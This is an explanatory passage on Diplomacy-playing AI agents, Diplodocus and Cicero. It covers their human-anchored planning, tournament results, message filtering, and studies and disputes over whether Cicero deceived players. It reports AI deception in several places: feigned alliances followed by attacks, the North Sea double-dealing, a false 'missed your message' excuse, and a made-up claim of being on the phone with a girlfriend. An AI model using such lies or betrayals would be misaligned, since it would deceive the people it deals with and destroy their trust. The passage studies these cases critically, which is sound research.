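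Suppose a player has two possible actions. People choose the first 80 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, but the first is worth 0.5 and the second 0.6. With λ at 0.1, the second action's advantage of 0.1 multiplies its odds by exp(0.1 / 0.1), or about 2.7. The odds of 0.8 to 0.2 become 0.8 to 0.54, which gives probabilities of about 0.60 and 0.40. Other values of λ give very different results:

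| λ | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 |

Choosing the two actions with probabilities 0.60 and 0.40 is the right compromise when λ is 0.1 because it scores higher on the objective than copying people exactly or always choosing the second action. Copying people exactly is worth 0.520 and has no penalty. Always choosing the second action is worth 0.600, but the penalty of 0.161 reduces this to 0.439. The mixture is worth 0.540 with a penalty of only 0.011, for a total of 0.530 (calculated from unrounded values).

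piKL predicts that people will mostly keep choosing the human favourite if it is only slightly worse than the alternative, but if it is a serious blunder, the formula's exponential term outweighs the human probabilities. An action that people never take has an anchor probability close to zero, so a modest advantage will not make it likely. This discourages the private conventions that tend to develop in self-play.

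In a real game, the value of one player's action depends on what the other six do. The algorithm therefore updates every player's policy, recalculates the values and repeats, averaging the policies as it goes. It considers up to 30 of the most likely actions for each player, each a full set of orders for the turn. A neural network estimates the value of the resulting position.

Jacob and colleagues compared several values of λ on 226 human games and in matches against six copies of the cloned policy. At 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as well as the cloned policy did and scored 1.4 times as much. At 0.001, it predicted people better than search without a penalty and scored slightly more, so a little human influence made the agent stronger, at least against human-like programs. In chess and Go, search with a human anchor predicted people's moves better than imitation alone, probably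 because good players plan ahead and imitation captures only part of that planning.

### Why one λ is not enough

A single λ implies that everyone departs from the cloned policy to the same degree. But real players differ in skill, and the same person may play one turn carefully and the next by habit. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin and colleagues therefore replaced the single λ with a range. Each time the algorithm updates a player's policy, it draws a random λ from that range, as if the player might be any of several types.

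This changes the predictions most when people might make a mistake. Suppose they make a certain mistake 20 per cent of the time, and it lowers their payoff by 0.5. With λ at 0.1, piKL predicts the mistake only 0.2 per cent of the time, and with λ at 1, about 13 per cent. If both types are equally common, the prediction is about 7 per cent, so the agent can prepare for the mistake without relying on it.

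A range also lets the agent use a different λ for its own play than it attributes to others. After the first turn, the agent in the paper, Diplodocus, assumed that each player's λ was equally likely to be 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, but chose its own orders with λ at 0.0001. At that setting, a one-percentage-point advantage in expected score multiplies an action's odds by exp(100), so the human anchor hardly restrains the agent. On the first turn it used 0.01, which produced more varied and more human openings. Human habits therefore influence Diplodocus's predictions about other players much more than its own choices.

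Diplodocus learned by self-play much as DORA did, but with the new algorithm in place of DORA's search for an equilibrium. The researchers built its anchor from the actions of the better half of the players in roughly 46,000 online games. The anchor stayed fixed throughout training, so self-play could not gradually drift away from it. One version, Diplodocus-Low, trained with a mixture of two λs, 0.0001 and 0.1. The other, Diplodocus-High, used 0.01 and 0.1.

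### The tournament

The researchers then organised 200 games with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent. The people knew that one player was an agent but not which one. To discourage collusion, they were paid by the hour and not by results. Four agents played 50 games each: the two versions of Diplodocus, DORA, and BRBot, which had learned the best response to a purely cloned policy.

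The ranking below covers the 43 participants, human and AI, who played at least five games. It uses Elo ratings, which account for opponents' strength, adjusted here for the advantages of different starting countries.

| Participant | Rank | Average score (± one standard error) | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Highest-ranked human | 2 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
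| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

The two versions of Diplodocus also had the highest average scores among everyone who played more than two games. This places them at expert level in a mixed field, but the researchers acknowledge that the margins of error are too wide to show that they were better than the best humans. DORA, which learned through self-play alone, scored 13 per cent, close to par, so it was a mediocre player among people.

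The tournament is weaker evidence for piKL itself. BRBot also learned from human games, and its score was within the margin of error of both versions of Diplodocus. The gap was much wider in separate games against a pool of programs, where the two versions scored 28 and 29 per cent and BRBot scored 18 per cent. But five of the eight programs in that pool used the same family of algorithm as Diplodocus, which may have made them easier for Diplodocus to predict.

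The three experts who criticised DORA's games also reviewed the other agents, without knowing which was which. Each named a version of Diplodocus as both the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed about which version. One preferred Diplodocus-Low, partly because its changes of alliance seemed predictable enough to exploit, and thought Diplodocus-High was "very much in it for itself". Another found Diplodocus-High good at cooperating but unable to adapt, because it often kept proposing its favoured alliance to a neighbour that had rejected it, even while that neighbour was attacking it.

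### A naval Germany and a false friend

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of surprising AI behaviour, includes a description of games with Diplodocus by Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped to develop Cicero. Germany traditionally relies on armies, but when Diplodocus played Germany, it built mainly fleets early and sent them towards Scandinavia. This left its western border weak, and a French attack could have ruined it. Most French players could have attacked but didn't, because they thought a Germany with so many fleets was no threat to them.

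The plan depended on how French players would respond, and the anchor to human play is meant to predict that. Diplodocus's own λ was close to zero, so it could still choose an opening that few people would risk, as long as it judged people's replies correctly.

In another game, Diplodocus played Italy and Zijlstra played Austria. Diplodocus moved into one of his home centres early, which players often treat as an act of war. Then it built two fleets, which are of little use against Austria, and repeatedly ordered support for his units when this served no tactical purpose. Zijlstra took the fleets and the support as signs that it would work with him. He began to cooperate and left himself slightly open, "at which point it immediately launched a crippling attack on me."

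This may not have been a planned deception, although it looks like one. Diplodocus works out a new policy every turn, and one of the experts had noticed that Diplodocus-Low seemed to reassess its alliances just as often. The highest-value option may have been friendly orders while Austria was well defended and an attack once it was not. Either way, the agent used a signal that people understand, and its objective gave it no reason to act in line with what the signal meant to Zijlstra.

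These are one player's recollections, and he chose memorable games. He also says he learned from the agent to push harder, when under attack, for areas that are easy to defend, such as Scandinavia and Iberia, and to worry less about his home centres. He still avoids the full naval opening, though he suspects it would raise his average score, because he hates the idea of throwing away a game he would otherwise do well in. Dharna and colleagues see this as a general difference between the agent, which is trained to maximize its average result, and people, who often care more about avoiding the worst one.

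Diplodocus is a clear example of an agent that plays in a human-compatible way in order to win. It could react to the latest orders on the board, but it learned how people play from thousands of strangers' games and built no lasting model of Zijlstra or anyone else. Its objective also gave no weight to his goals. The penalty in piKL measures distance from what people do, not from what they want, so raising λ would only make the agent play more like the people in its records, who also betray their allies. It would not make the agent give more weight to its partners' goals.

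## Cicero: negotiating with people in Diplomacy

In the full game of Diplomacy, players can send private messages to propose a joint attack, promise support or lie about either. Meta built Cicero to play this version with people and described it in the journal *Science* in 2022. Cicero plans much as Diplodocus does, but it also takes account of what players have told it and uses a language model to reply.

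Meta's 2022 announcement, *CICERO*, divides a turn into four steps. Cicero first predicts what everyone will do. It then refines the predictions and uses them to plan moves for itself and for the player it is writing to. Next, it generates several possible messages about that plan, and finally it filters out the bad ones. Bakhtin and colleagues call the planned moves for the two players an "intent". The intent connects the planning to the conversation by setting what the language model writes about.

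### Predicting the other players

Cicero starts with a neural network, trained on human games, that predicts players' orders from the board, recent turns and Cicero's conversations. False messages can easily distort its predictions. In one position, it gave a 94 per cent probability to England carrying an army to Norway. Bakhtin and colleagues then added a message in which Russia thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium. England had not agreed to this, but the network now gave the move to Belgium a probability of 85 per cent. In human games, players tend to send such thanks only after a real agreement, so the network had probably learned to associate the two.

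Cicero therefore uses the network only as the anchor for piKL, the algorithm from the previous section that balances expected score against closeness to human play. If a message makes the network rate a move as likely even though it would hurt the player making it, piKL lowers that move's probability. Cicero predicts what the sender will do from both the conversation and the sender's interests, rather than trying to determine whether a particular message is a lie.

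Conversations are private, so Cicero runs this calculation separately with each of the other six players. If Italy has secretly agreed with Austria to move to Venice, for example, France should not be able to prepare for it. But the other players also make agreements that Cicero can't see. Germany may have promised to support France into either Ruhr or Munich, and their orders will match whichever they chose. To allow for this, Cicero samples 1,000 combinations of the other players' orders and gives more weight to orders that tend to go together.

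It then chooses the orders *a* for its own units that maximise

expected score + 0.003 × ln τ(*a*),

where τ(*a*) is the probability that a person in Cicero's position, after the same conversations, would give those orders. Suppose that people would be ten times as likely to keep a promise as to break it in a certain way. Breaking it then costs Cicero 0.003 × ln 10, or about 0.7 percentage points of expected score. If the betrayal would gain more than that, Cicero prefers it. When it predicts other players, it mostly uses larger weights than 0.003, so conversation has more influence on what Cicero expects from others than on what it does itself.

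### Three replies to a peace offer

To illustrate the effect of conversation, Bakhtin and colleagues use a position in which Cicero, playing France, is fighting England, though both would benefit from stopping. Cicero offers to end the fight so that England can concentrate on Russia and France on Italy. The researchers compare three possible replies.

| England's reply | Cicero's assessment | Cicero's plan |
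|---|---|---|
| It will leave the English Channel if Cicero's fleet returns to the North Atlantic | England will withdraw to the North Sea (85% likely) | Withdraw the fleet and start moving armies away from the coast |
| It refuses, because Cicero has been fighting it all game | England will attack (about 90% likely) | Attack Edinburgh with the fleet and keep the armies on the coast |
| It will leave the Channel if Cicero moves its units out of Kiel and Holland | Leaving Kiel and Holland would be too dangerous | Withdraw the fleet but keep the armies on the coast |

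The board is the same in all three cases, so the different plans come from the replies. The first and third replies both begin with "Yes!" and offer to leave the Channel. An agent that only imitated people might accept either, since players who get an enthusiastic yes often do what they discussed. Planning lets Cicero recognise that accepting the third offer would leave it open to attack. Cicero still responds to that offer by withdrawing its fleet, but it does not accept England's terms.

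### Choosing what to propose

Cicero also has to decide what to ask of the other player. It first makes a shortlist of possible moves. To be included, a move must be at least a tenth as likely as the most likely move under both piKL's prediction of what the player will do and a separate model of what people would discuss at that point in the conversation. Cicero then picks the move on the shortlist that gives it the highest expected score.

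The table below shows an invented example in which Cicero is writing to Italy. For simplicity, we assume all three moves would be natural to discuss, so only piKL's prediction matters.

| Italy's move | Probability | Italy's expected score | Cicero's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack France | 50% | 22% | 15% |
| Join Cicero against Turkey | 20% | 17% | 19% |
| Leave Venice undefended | 1% | 9% | 24% |

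Cicero would benefit most if Italy left Venice undefended, but the probability of that is below the 5 per cent cut-off, so it proposes the attack on Turkey. Italy would do better attacking France, and an agent that valued Italy's score as much as its own would propose that attack instead, because the two scores add up to 37 rather than 36. Italy's interests help determine which moves Cicero shortlists, but not how it chooses among them.

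On its project page, Meta describes a conversation in which Cicero played Austria. Italy offered to support a move into the Aegean Sea. This would have helped Cicero against Turkey but left it more exposed if Italy changed sides. Cicero instead suggested that Italy move to the Eastern Mediterranean, which committed Italy more deeply to the alliance and kept Austrian territory safer. Italy agreed.

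### How the messages came to match the plans

The training data came from webDiplomacy.net, where people had played 125,261 games. Players had exchanged nearly 13 million messages in 40,408 of these games. The researchers wanted a language model that would write a suitable message for any intent, so they needed to label each human message with the moves it was about.

The obvious labels were the orders the players went on to give, but these often had little to do with the message. A player might promise to leave Munich alone and then attack it. Trained on enough examples like this, the model would learn to promise peace when it planned to attack. Players also changed their plans in good faith after further discussion.

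Bakhtin and colleagues instead trained another model to infer the moves from the conversation. To reduce the influence of lies, they removed from its training data the 5 per cent of turns rated most likely to be followed by complaints such as "you lied to me last turn". When labelling a message, they cut the conversation off at that point so that later changes of plan could not affect the label. They then added an invented message from each player confirming that they had entered the orders. The model would therefore label a request to move from Munich to Burgundy with that move, even if the recipient later refused.

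The researchers checked the method on 194 messages they had labelled by hand. Each row in the table adds one improvement to the row above it.

| Labelling method | Labels that contained the right orders |
|---|---|
| Basic model | 77% |
| Start from a model already trained on Diplomacy conversations | 87% |
| Add the invented messages of agreement | 93% |
| Remove turns with likely lies | 97% |

They then trained a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, small by today's standards, to predict each human message from the conversation, the board and the label. The labels predicted the messages so well that the model learned to rely on them. During a game, Cicero replaces the label with its own plan. If the plan is to enter Bulgaria with the other player's help, the model will probably generate a message asking for support into Bulgaria.

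Two expert players, both members of the research team, judged unfiltered messages for 126 situations without knowing which version of the model had written them. They found 93 per cent of Cicero's messages consistent with its plan, compared with 83 per cent for a version that could see the board but had no intents. They rated 37 per cent of Cicero's messages as notably better than an average person's, compared with 29 per cent for the other version.

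The intent always contains the move Cicero currently plans to make, so its messages are usually honest about its plans. But Cicero replans whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays its latest plan. It can therefore break a promise that was honest when it was sent.

### Filtering the messages

Several filters check Cicero's candidate messages before it sends anything. The first screens for nonsense. The researchers corrupted human messages, for example by swapping place names or changing numbers, and trained 16 classifiers to tell the corrupted versions from the originals. In a test on 362 messages, the classifiers together caught 83 per cent of the nonsense. They rejected about half of the messages that Cicero generated in its league games.

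The next filter checks whether a message is consistent with Cicero's plan. It calculates how likely the planned move would seem before and after the message, and rejects the message if the move becomes noticeably less likely. In a test on 1,013 messages, the filter caught 65 per cent of the contradictions but also rejected 24 per cent of the other messages. The 65 per cent is a rough estimate because only 20 of the messages were contradictions.

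Honest messages can also harm the sender, for example by telling a neighbour which of their provinces the sender is about to attack. For each of eight candidate messages, Cicero predicts how the recipient would respond and how well its own planned move would then turn out. If the predicted outcomes of the best and worst candidates differ enough, it rejects the bottom three and chooses at random from the rest. When experts compared accepted and rejected messages, they favoured the accepted ones in 62 per cent of the cases where they had a preference, a modest improvement on chance.

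Markus Zijlstra, who also played against Diplodocus, told Dharna and colleagues that this filter sometimes led to silence. When Cicero planned to betray a player, or do something that would annoy them, every honest message about the plan could be harmful, so it sent none. The same could happen after an ally rejected Cicero's proposal and suggested something worse for Cicero. If the filter for harmful messages never rejected more than three of eight candidates, it could not have caused the silence alone. The other filters probably contributed, and a separate model that decided whether to write to a player may have too.

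After such a silence, Cicero often apologised on the next turn and said it hadn't seen the player's message in time. Zijlstra thinks it picked this up from the training data, where people often make that excuse after failing to reply. Players frequently accepted it and kept cooperating, unless Cicero used it on them repeatedly. Cicero's intents couldn't have prevented this false excuse because they cover only present and future moves. They can keep Cicero honest about its plans, but not about why it did something earlier.

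### Forty games in an online league

Bakhtin and colleagues entered Cicero in 40 games of a league on webDiplomacy.net between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn. Cicero faced 82 people and sent 5,277 messages. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who played more than one game. It came second among the 19 who played at least five games, behind someone who averaged 35 per cent over 11 games. Cicero also won an eight-game tournament within the league.

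These results show that Cicero was much stronger than the average player in this league. The phrase "more than double" exaggerates its lead, though, because every point Cicero gains lowers the other players' total. When Cicero takes 25.8 per cent, the other six players can average only 12.4. Cicero's average was about 1.8 times the 14.3 per cent that each player would get from an equal split. Many of its opponents also played only one or two games.

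It is harder to tell how much of Cicero's success came from talking. The researchers counted how often Cicero and another player successfully coordinated a move, with one supporting it and the other making it. This happened 2.6 times per game on average, but would have happened 2.1 times if Cicero had played the orders it was planning at the start of each turn, before any messages. Conversation therefore helped Cicero coordinate, but the people in these games still coordinated more often, at 3.5 times per game.

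Simulated games were less informative. Cicero averaged 32 per cent against six agents that only imitated people, but sending about four times as many messages raised its score to 50 per cent. The content of the messages hardly seemed to matter, since a talkative version without intents or filters scored 52 per cent. The imitators had learned that people who exchange many friendly messages tend to be friendly, which made them easy to exploit. Sending more messages made almost no difference against six copies of Cicero.

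Meta claimed that people often preferred working with Cicero to working with other humans. The *Science* article reports no measurement of this preference, and Cicero's high score does not establish it. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* later examined Cicero's communication in new games with people and found that it was much more limited than Cicero's strategy.

The researchers did not tell players in the league games that one of them was an AI. The website told its users in general terms that it took part in AI research, and players could not see each other's usernames during a game. Bakhtin and colleagues wanted to know whether Cicero could pass as human, and they expected people to treat a known AI differently. In their earlier experiments without messages, several participants said they had tried to identify the agent so they could attack it. After the study, the researchers told all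 the players about Cicero and asked for permission to publish their conversations.

No message during the games suggested that anyone had recognised Cicero as an AI, although one player voiced a suspicion in a chat after a game. Cicero made mistakes that could have revealed it. In one test game, it asked Italy to move to Venice and later objected to the move. The researchers suspect that the five-minute limit helped Cicero pass as human, because people who are short of time make similar mistakes. The league therefore shows how people cooperated with a partner they took for human. The experiments with S++ showed that people may cooperate less with the same agent once they know it is an AI.

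Cicero needed a large collection of human games and a planning system built for Diplomacy, but newer language models can play without either. *Democratizing Diplomacy (2025)* presents software that lets any large language model play the full game. The software makes models easier to compare but does not make them as good as Cicero.

### What Cicero adapted to

Cicero adapted to people in general by learning their language and habits of play. It also adapted to the particular people in a game, since a single reply from England could change its prediction and plan. This partner modelling went further than Diplodocus could go using only the orders on the board.

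Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero reasoned about conversation only in terms of the current turn's moves. Its intents included some moves for later turns, but it produced these by imitating people, not by planning. It had no model of how a message might affect a relationship over the rest of the game, so it could betray an ally for a small gain without working out how the loss of trust would hurt it later. The network that estimated the value of future positions took the board and recent orders as input, but not the conversations. Past messages could still affect Cicero's predictions, so it might expect an angry player to attack, but it did not plan ahead to keep players' goodwill.

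The researchers also note that intents gave Cicero little control over other uses of conversation, such as asking questions, explaining its actions or choosing when to reveal information. If a player said they would rather finish second with a loyal ally than win by betraying one, Cicero could use this to predict the player's next move, but it could not treat the preference as a reason to act differently for that player's sake.

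Meta's project page describes Cicero's plans as often mutually beneficial, and many probably were. People seldom agree to a plan that harms them, so an agent that needs their agreement has to offer them something. Cicero was also honest for strategic reasons. According to Zijlstra, its messages were kept in line with its plans because players who lie too often lose the trust they need. Cicero's objective gave no weight to whether its partners reached their own goals or enjoyed the game, which corresponds to setting *w* to zero in the A/B game.

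## Cicero when players knew it was there: winning and cooperating compared

The people in Cicero's league games thought it was human, and the results showed much more about how well it scored than about how well it cooperated. *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, a 2024 study by researchers at the University of Maryland, Princeton and two other universities, examined both in 24 new games in which people knew beforehand that they would be playing with an AI. The researchers measured how often players persuaded each other to make a move and how often they broke agreements.

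Each game had two to four people, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. Over the 24 games, people took 69 seats and Cicero took 99. The researchers recruited players from online Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Most games stopped after 14 movement turns, with ten minutes for each turn.

Before anyone could talk, people entered the orders they planned to give, and the researchers logged Cicero's plan. People marked each message they sent as true, neutral or a lie, and each message they received as true or a lie. They also guessed which opponents were AIs. The players exchanged 27,665 messages, of which Cicero sent 20,270.

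### How to measure a broken promise

The researchers trained a program to translate messages into abstract meaning representation, a notation that records who is doing what to whom. Its training data came from 8,878 hand-labelled utterances in earlier human games. About half expressed no move, and only 598 gave every detail of one. Players can all see the map, so they often leave out which unit they mean or where it is.

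The paper illustrates its two main measures with an exchange between England and Germany. England has a fleet in Norway and Germany has one in the Skagerrak, the sea to the south. England tells Germany that it could take St Petersburg from Russia if it were in Sweden, and offers to support the move there. Germany agrees.

A suggestion counts as persuasive when the suggested move is in the recipient's final orders but was not in the orders they entered before talking. For example, England has persuaded Germany if Germany planned to send its fleet to the North Sea before they talked, but sends it to Sweden after England suggests that move.

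The researchers define a broken commitment as any move that a player promised or agreed to make but left out of their final orders. Germany breaks a commitment if it agrees to go to Sweden and then attacks Norway. It also breaks one if it sends the fleet to Denmark instead, to defend against France, and forgets to tell England. The researchers count this as deception even if Germany meant no harm, because England may have relied on the agreement when giving its own orders.

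Neither measure establishes a cause or a motive. If England suggested that Germany move to Sweden and Germany did so for its own reasons, the move would still count as persuasion.

### Twenty wins in 24 games

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. This is less one-sided than it sounds, because copies of Cicero held 59 per cent of the seats and would have won about 14 games if everyone had been equally good. The number of supply centres each player held at the end is better evidence of Cicero's strength. Cicero averaged more than people did with every one of the seven countries:

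| Country | Cicero's average | People's average |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 7.9 | 1.0 |
| England | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| France | 7.7 | 6.7 |
| Germany | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| Italy | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Russia | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| Turkey | 6.9 | 1.1 |

Some of these averages come from very few games. People played England only five times, for example, and France 14 times.

The researchers also concluded that people could reliably tell which players were Cicero. Their score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of a person's guesses were right with how many of the AIs they found, averaged 0.58 after the first turn and 0.81 by the end of the game. But about two-thirds of each person's opponents were copies of Cicero. If the score measures how well people picked out Cicero, as it appears to, someone who labelled all six opponents as AIs would also have scored about 0.8. Fewer than a third of the players' survey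 responses agreed with the statement "I am able to identify all AIs."

### Persuasion and promises

People and Cicero both tried to persuade someone in about 8 per cent of their messages, but people succeeded more often. People also broke more commitments than Cicero did.

| Sender and recipient | Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
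| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.57% |

People were about twice as likely to change their plans for another person as they were for Cicero. Cicero was also harder to persuade than people were. Being hard to persuade protects an agent from bad advice and lies, but an ally with a good idea will often fail to get Cicero to act on it.

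Cicero's low success rate may reflect players' knowledge that there were AIs in the game rather than poor arguments. The experiments with S++ found that people cooperate less with a partner they believe is a machine. All 24 games disclosed the AI, so there is no comparison to show how much of the gap this explains.

Cicero's way of choosing proposals may also have lowered its score, which rewards changing another player's mind. It shortlists moves that the recipient is already fairly likely to make. Good partners often don't need to persuade each other, but if the recipient had already planned the proposed move, Cicero gets no credit, even though the two players coordinated successfully.

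The figures for broken commitments are less certain. Expert players checked 4,792 messages, of which the program had flagged 39 as broken commitments. They judged only 20 of those to be lies, and found eight lies that the program had missed. If false alarms are equally common in everyone's messages, they add about 0.4 percentage points to each rate in the table, and removing them would make Cicero's rate even lower relative to people's. If the program makes more mistakes with people's looser English than with Cicero's, those mistakes account for part of the difference between the rates. The rates for messages to people are based on only 53 flagged messages from Cicero and 35 from other people.

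These rates are also per message, not per promise. Cicero sent about 205 messages per seat and people about 107. If a larger share of Cicero's messages were small talk or questions, its rate would be lower even with promises kept no more reliably than people kept theirs.

The program could detect only broken promises about particular moves. In one game, Cicero, playing Turkey, proposed an alliance to a person playing Italy. The person pretended to agree, on condition that Turkey didn't build too many fleets. The program found no broken commitment because the reply didn't mention a move. It also looked back only as far as the previous message, so it could miss a promise made several messages before the betrayal. The true rates of deception were therefore probably higher for everyone.

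### People lied to Cicero and thought it was lying

Players' own labels give a different view of honesty from the program's:

| | With Cicero | With other people |
|---|---|---|
| Messages people sent and marked as lies | 273 of 5,151 (5.3%) | 45 of 2,276 (2.0%) |
| Messages people received and took for lies | 1,005 of 6,960 (14.4%) | 162 of 2,276 (7.1%) |

Per message received, people lied to Cicero between two and three times as often as they lied to each other. The paper gives lower rates of lying, 3.7 per cent to Cicero and 0.6 per cent to other people, because it divides both counts by all the messages people sent. The gap between those rates is wider, about six to one, because people also sent Cicero more than twice as many messages as they sent each other.

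The researchers think people lied more to Cicero because they believed it wouldn't hold a grudge. This resembles how people exploit cooperative machines in the prisoner's dilemma. People also suspected lies from Cicero twice as often as from each other, so some may have been lying to a partner they already distrusted.

Players often misjudged who was lying. They caught only five of the 45 lies that people told each other. Experts who reviewed a sample of 1,868 messages that people had received agreed with only five of the 289 accusations. The 14.4 per cent therefore measures how little people trusted Cicero rather than how often it lied. Cicero sometimes contradicted itself or misread the board, and people may take such mistakes for lies.

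The survey, which drew 42 responses to most questions, suggests that many people found Cicero a frustrating partner. The table leaves out neutral answers.

| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| I was able to make plans with other players | 33% | 31% |
| I was able to make plans with the AIs | 29% | 52% |
| Human players communicated transparently | 45% | 21% |
| AI players communicated transparently | 17% | 38% |
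| I enjoy talking with the AIs | 14% | 52% |

These answers are hard to reconcile with Meta's claim that people often preferred to work with Cicero. But people in the league did not know that Cicero was an AI, and nobody in the new study was asked whether they enjoyed talking with humans.

Jonathan May, one of the researchers, was harsher about Cicero's conversation. Lee's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, a news article from May's institute, quotes him as calling it "garbage" that did not reflect what Cicero was doing. The study's figures don't fully support this, since the program found that Cicero seldom went back on a stated move. May's description may better fit the talk that the program could not check, such as remarks about friendship, trust and long-term plans.

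### How much talk mattered among copies of Cicero

The researchers also ran 180 games in which Cicero played all seven countries, but only three of the seven copies could send messages. In a third of the games, those three wrote as usual. In another third, only the parts of their messages about moves were delivered. In the rest, the program replaced their messages with random ones from old human games, matched by country and year.

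The country a copy of Cicero drew mattered far more than whether its messages made sense. Letting it talk about moves, the most successful of the three conditions, added 0.2 supply centres compared with having it send random messages (95 per cent confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9), so the true effect could be zero. Playing France added 2.8 centres compared with playing Russia, an average country in these games (interval 2.0 to 3.6).

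This supports the view that Cicero won mainly through its moves. It also fits Bakhtin and colleagues' finding that sending more messages made almost no difference when Cicero played against copies of itself. But that finding can't show how much messages matter among people. Copies of Cicero seldom persuade one another, so good messages could achieve little. People respond to tone, flattery and old grievances, and can decide to attack someone who never writes to them. The researchers planned games with people in which Cicero could send only messages about moves. That would be a better test, but they reported no results from it.

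### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they controlled Cicero's messages so that it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners." Mike Lewis, one of the developers, went further on Twitter, saying that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab", as quoted in Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*. The team, posting on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, said that Cicero did not lie on purpose but might not follow through on a discussion because it could change its mind. Andrew Goff, an expert player on the team, added that Cicero meant its messages when it sent them.

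Park, Goldstein and colleagues rejected this in *AI Deception* (2023), published in *Patterns* the following year. They examined the transcripts that Meta had released and concluded that Cicero had become "an expert liar." They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve something other than the truth. This definition does not require an AI system to have beliefs or intentions, so they did not have to settle whether Cicero could mean anything it said.

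Park and colleagues' main example comes from a game in which Cicero played France. Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that Cicero cannot simply have changed its mind, because it had planned the attack with Germany before promising to defend England.

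They also give two examples of betrayal. In the same game, Cicero agreed with England that both would keep their units out of a shared zone, and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another game, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the person playing Russia asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to betray it first.

A forum essay, *We need to talk about Cicero*, goes through the North Sea messages one at a time. Because Cicero replans with every message, each one could in principle have matched its plan at that moment, which would mean that Cicero sincerely planned to support England and dropped the plan seconds later. The essay accepts that this is technically possible but calls it an absurd way to think about deception. An intention that can change after every message is hardly an intention, and a player who relied on Cicero's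 promise would lose the province whether or not the promise was sincere when made.

Cicero's design suggests how the exchange could have happened without a lasting plan to trick England. Its language model was given all of Cicero's conversations, including the one with Germany, before it wrote to England. It was trained on human games, in which players who have agreed to attack someone often reassure their victim. Park and colleagues describe Cicero as trained on a "truthful" part of the data, but Cicero's developers removed likely lies only when they trained the model that labelled messages with moves, so the language model's training data still included them.

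The labels were supposed to limit those lies by tying each message to planned orders. But the promise to defend England if someone invades is conditional, and a list of orders for the turn has no obvious way to express a condition. Cicero may have just written what a person would say. If so, "premeditated" and "honest" overstate its planning and sincerity, respectively. The transcripts can't settle this, but a record of Cicero's plan when it sent each message would show whether the promise to England matched that plan.

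A handful of striking examples can't show how often Cicero deceived people. The 24-game study compared Cicero with people, though with different players and several copies of Cicero in each game. By its measure, which also ignores intentions, Cicero broke commitments to people about half as often per message as people did to each other. It was also much worse at persuading them. These results are hard to reconcile with the description "expert liar", but they don't rebut the examples.

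People change their minds too. In the 24-game study, a person playing France told Germany that they could both stay out of Burgundy, marked the message as true and then moved into Burgundy. This person was honest by the developers' standard, but by Park and colleagues' standard, that depends on whether such reversals form a pattern.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) makes a similar choice to Park and colleagues. It proposes safety levels for research on deception based on the harm a system could do, whatever its developers intended. This is a sensible way to decide on precautions, but it is less useful for finding out why a system misled someone. A system that plans to deceive needs a different fix from one that keeps changing its plans without telling its partner.

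In a joint attack, a player most needs the partner to provide the promised support. S# was more dependable in this respect because it committed to a strategy for several rounds, whereas Cicero could drop an agreement before the turn was over.

### Silence and the late apology

A player who drops an agreement can still limit the damage by warning the other player in time. The forum essay gives the example of someone who agrees to share a flat and then gets a job in another city. Telling the prospective flatmate at once does much less damage than saying nothing for weeks. Cicero had no rule requiring such a warning. Markus Zijlstra reports that it stopped writing to players it planned to hurt, which suggests that its message filters often prevented one.

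When Cicero stayed silent in these cases, its ally was left relying on what it had said earlier. The silence wasn't a new lie, but if Cicero had already promised a move it no longer planned to make, failing to make it would count as a broken commitment in the 24-game study.

Cicero often said afterwards that it had missed the player's message, which was false. Zijlstra recalls it adding that it would otherwise have changed its orders. That was also false, because it had chosen the orders that suited it better. Players who accepted the excuse kept working with Cicero, which was by then in a much stronger position than if it had done what they asked.

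Park and colleagues found a similar excuse in a game where Cicero's servers had been down for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, Cicero said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues suggest that this lie may have increased the player's trust by making Cicero seem human. The program in the 24-game study would not have detected it, because it was unrelated to any move.

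Zijlstra's account is one insider's recollection, and he doesn't say how often this happened. If it is accurate, some players kept cooperating with Cicero because they thought it had made a mistake, when it had put its own score first. Dharna and colleagues note that the tactic could destroy an ally's trust if Cicero used it too often.

Cicero's filter compared messages only by how they would affect Cicero's own score. A warning such as "I'm going to take Munich this turn, so don't count on my support" makes the sender's move less of a surprise but may save the ally a province. If the filter had also counted the ally's loss, it would sometimes have let such a warning through.

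## Coins and Hanabi: which partners people prefer

About half of the people surveyed after playing with Cicero did not enjoy talking with it, but they had no other AI in the game to compare it with. In studies of two simpler games, Coins and Hanabi, people played with several AI partners and said which they preferred. They tended to prefer partners they scored well with, but the score explained only part of their preference.

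### Coins

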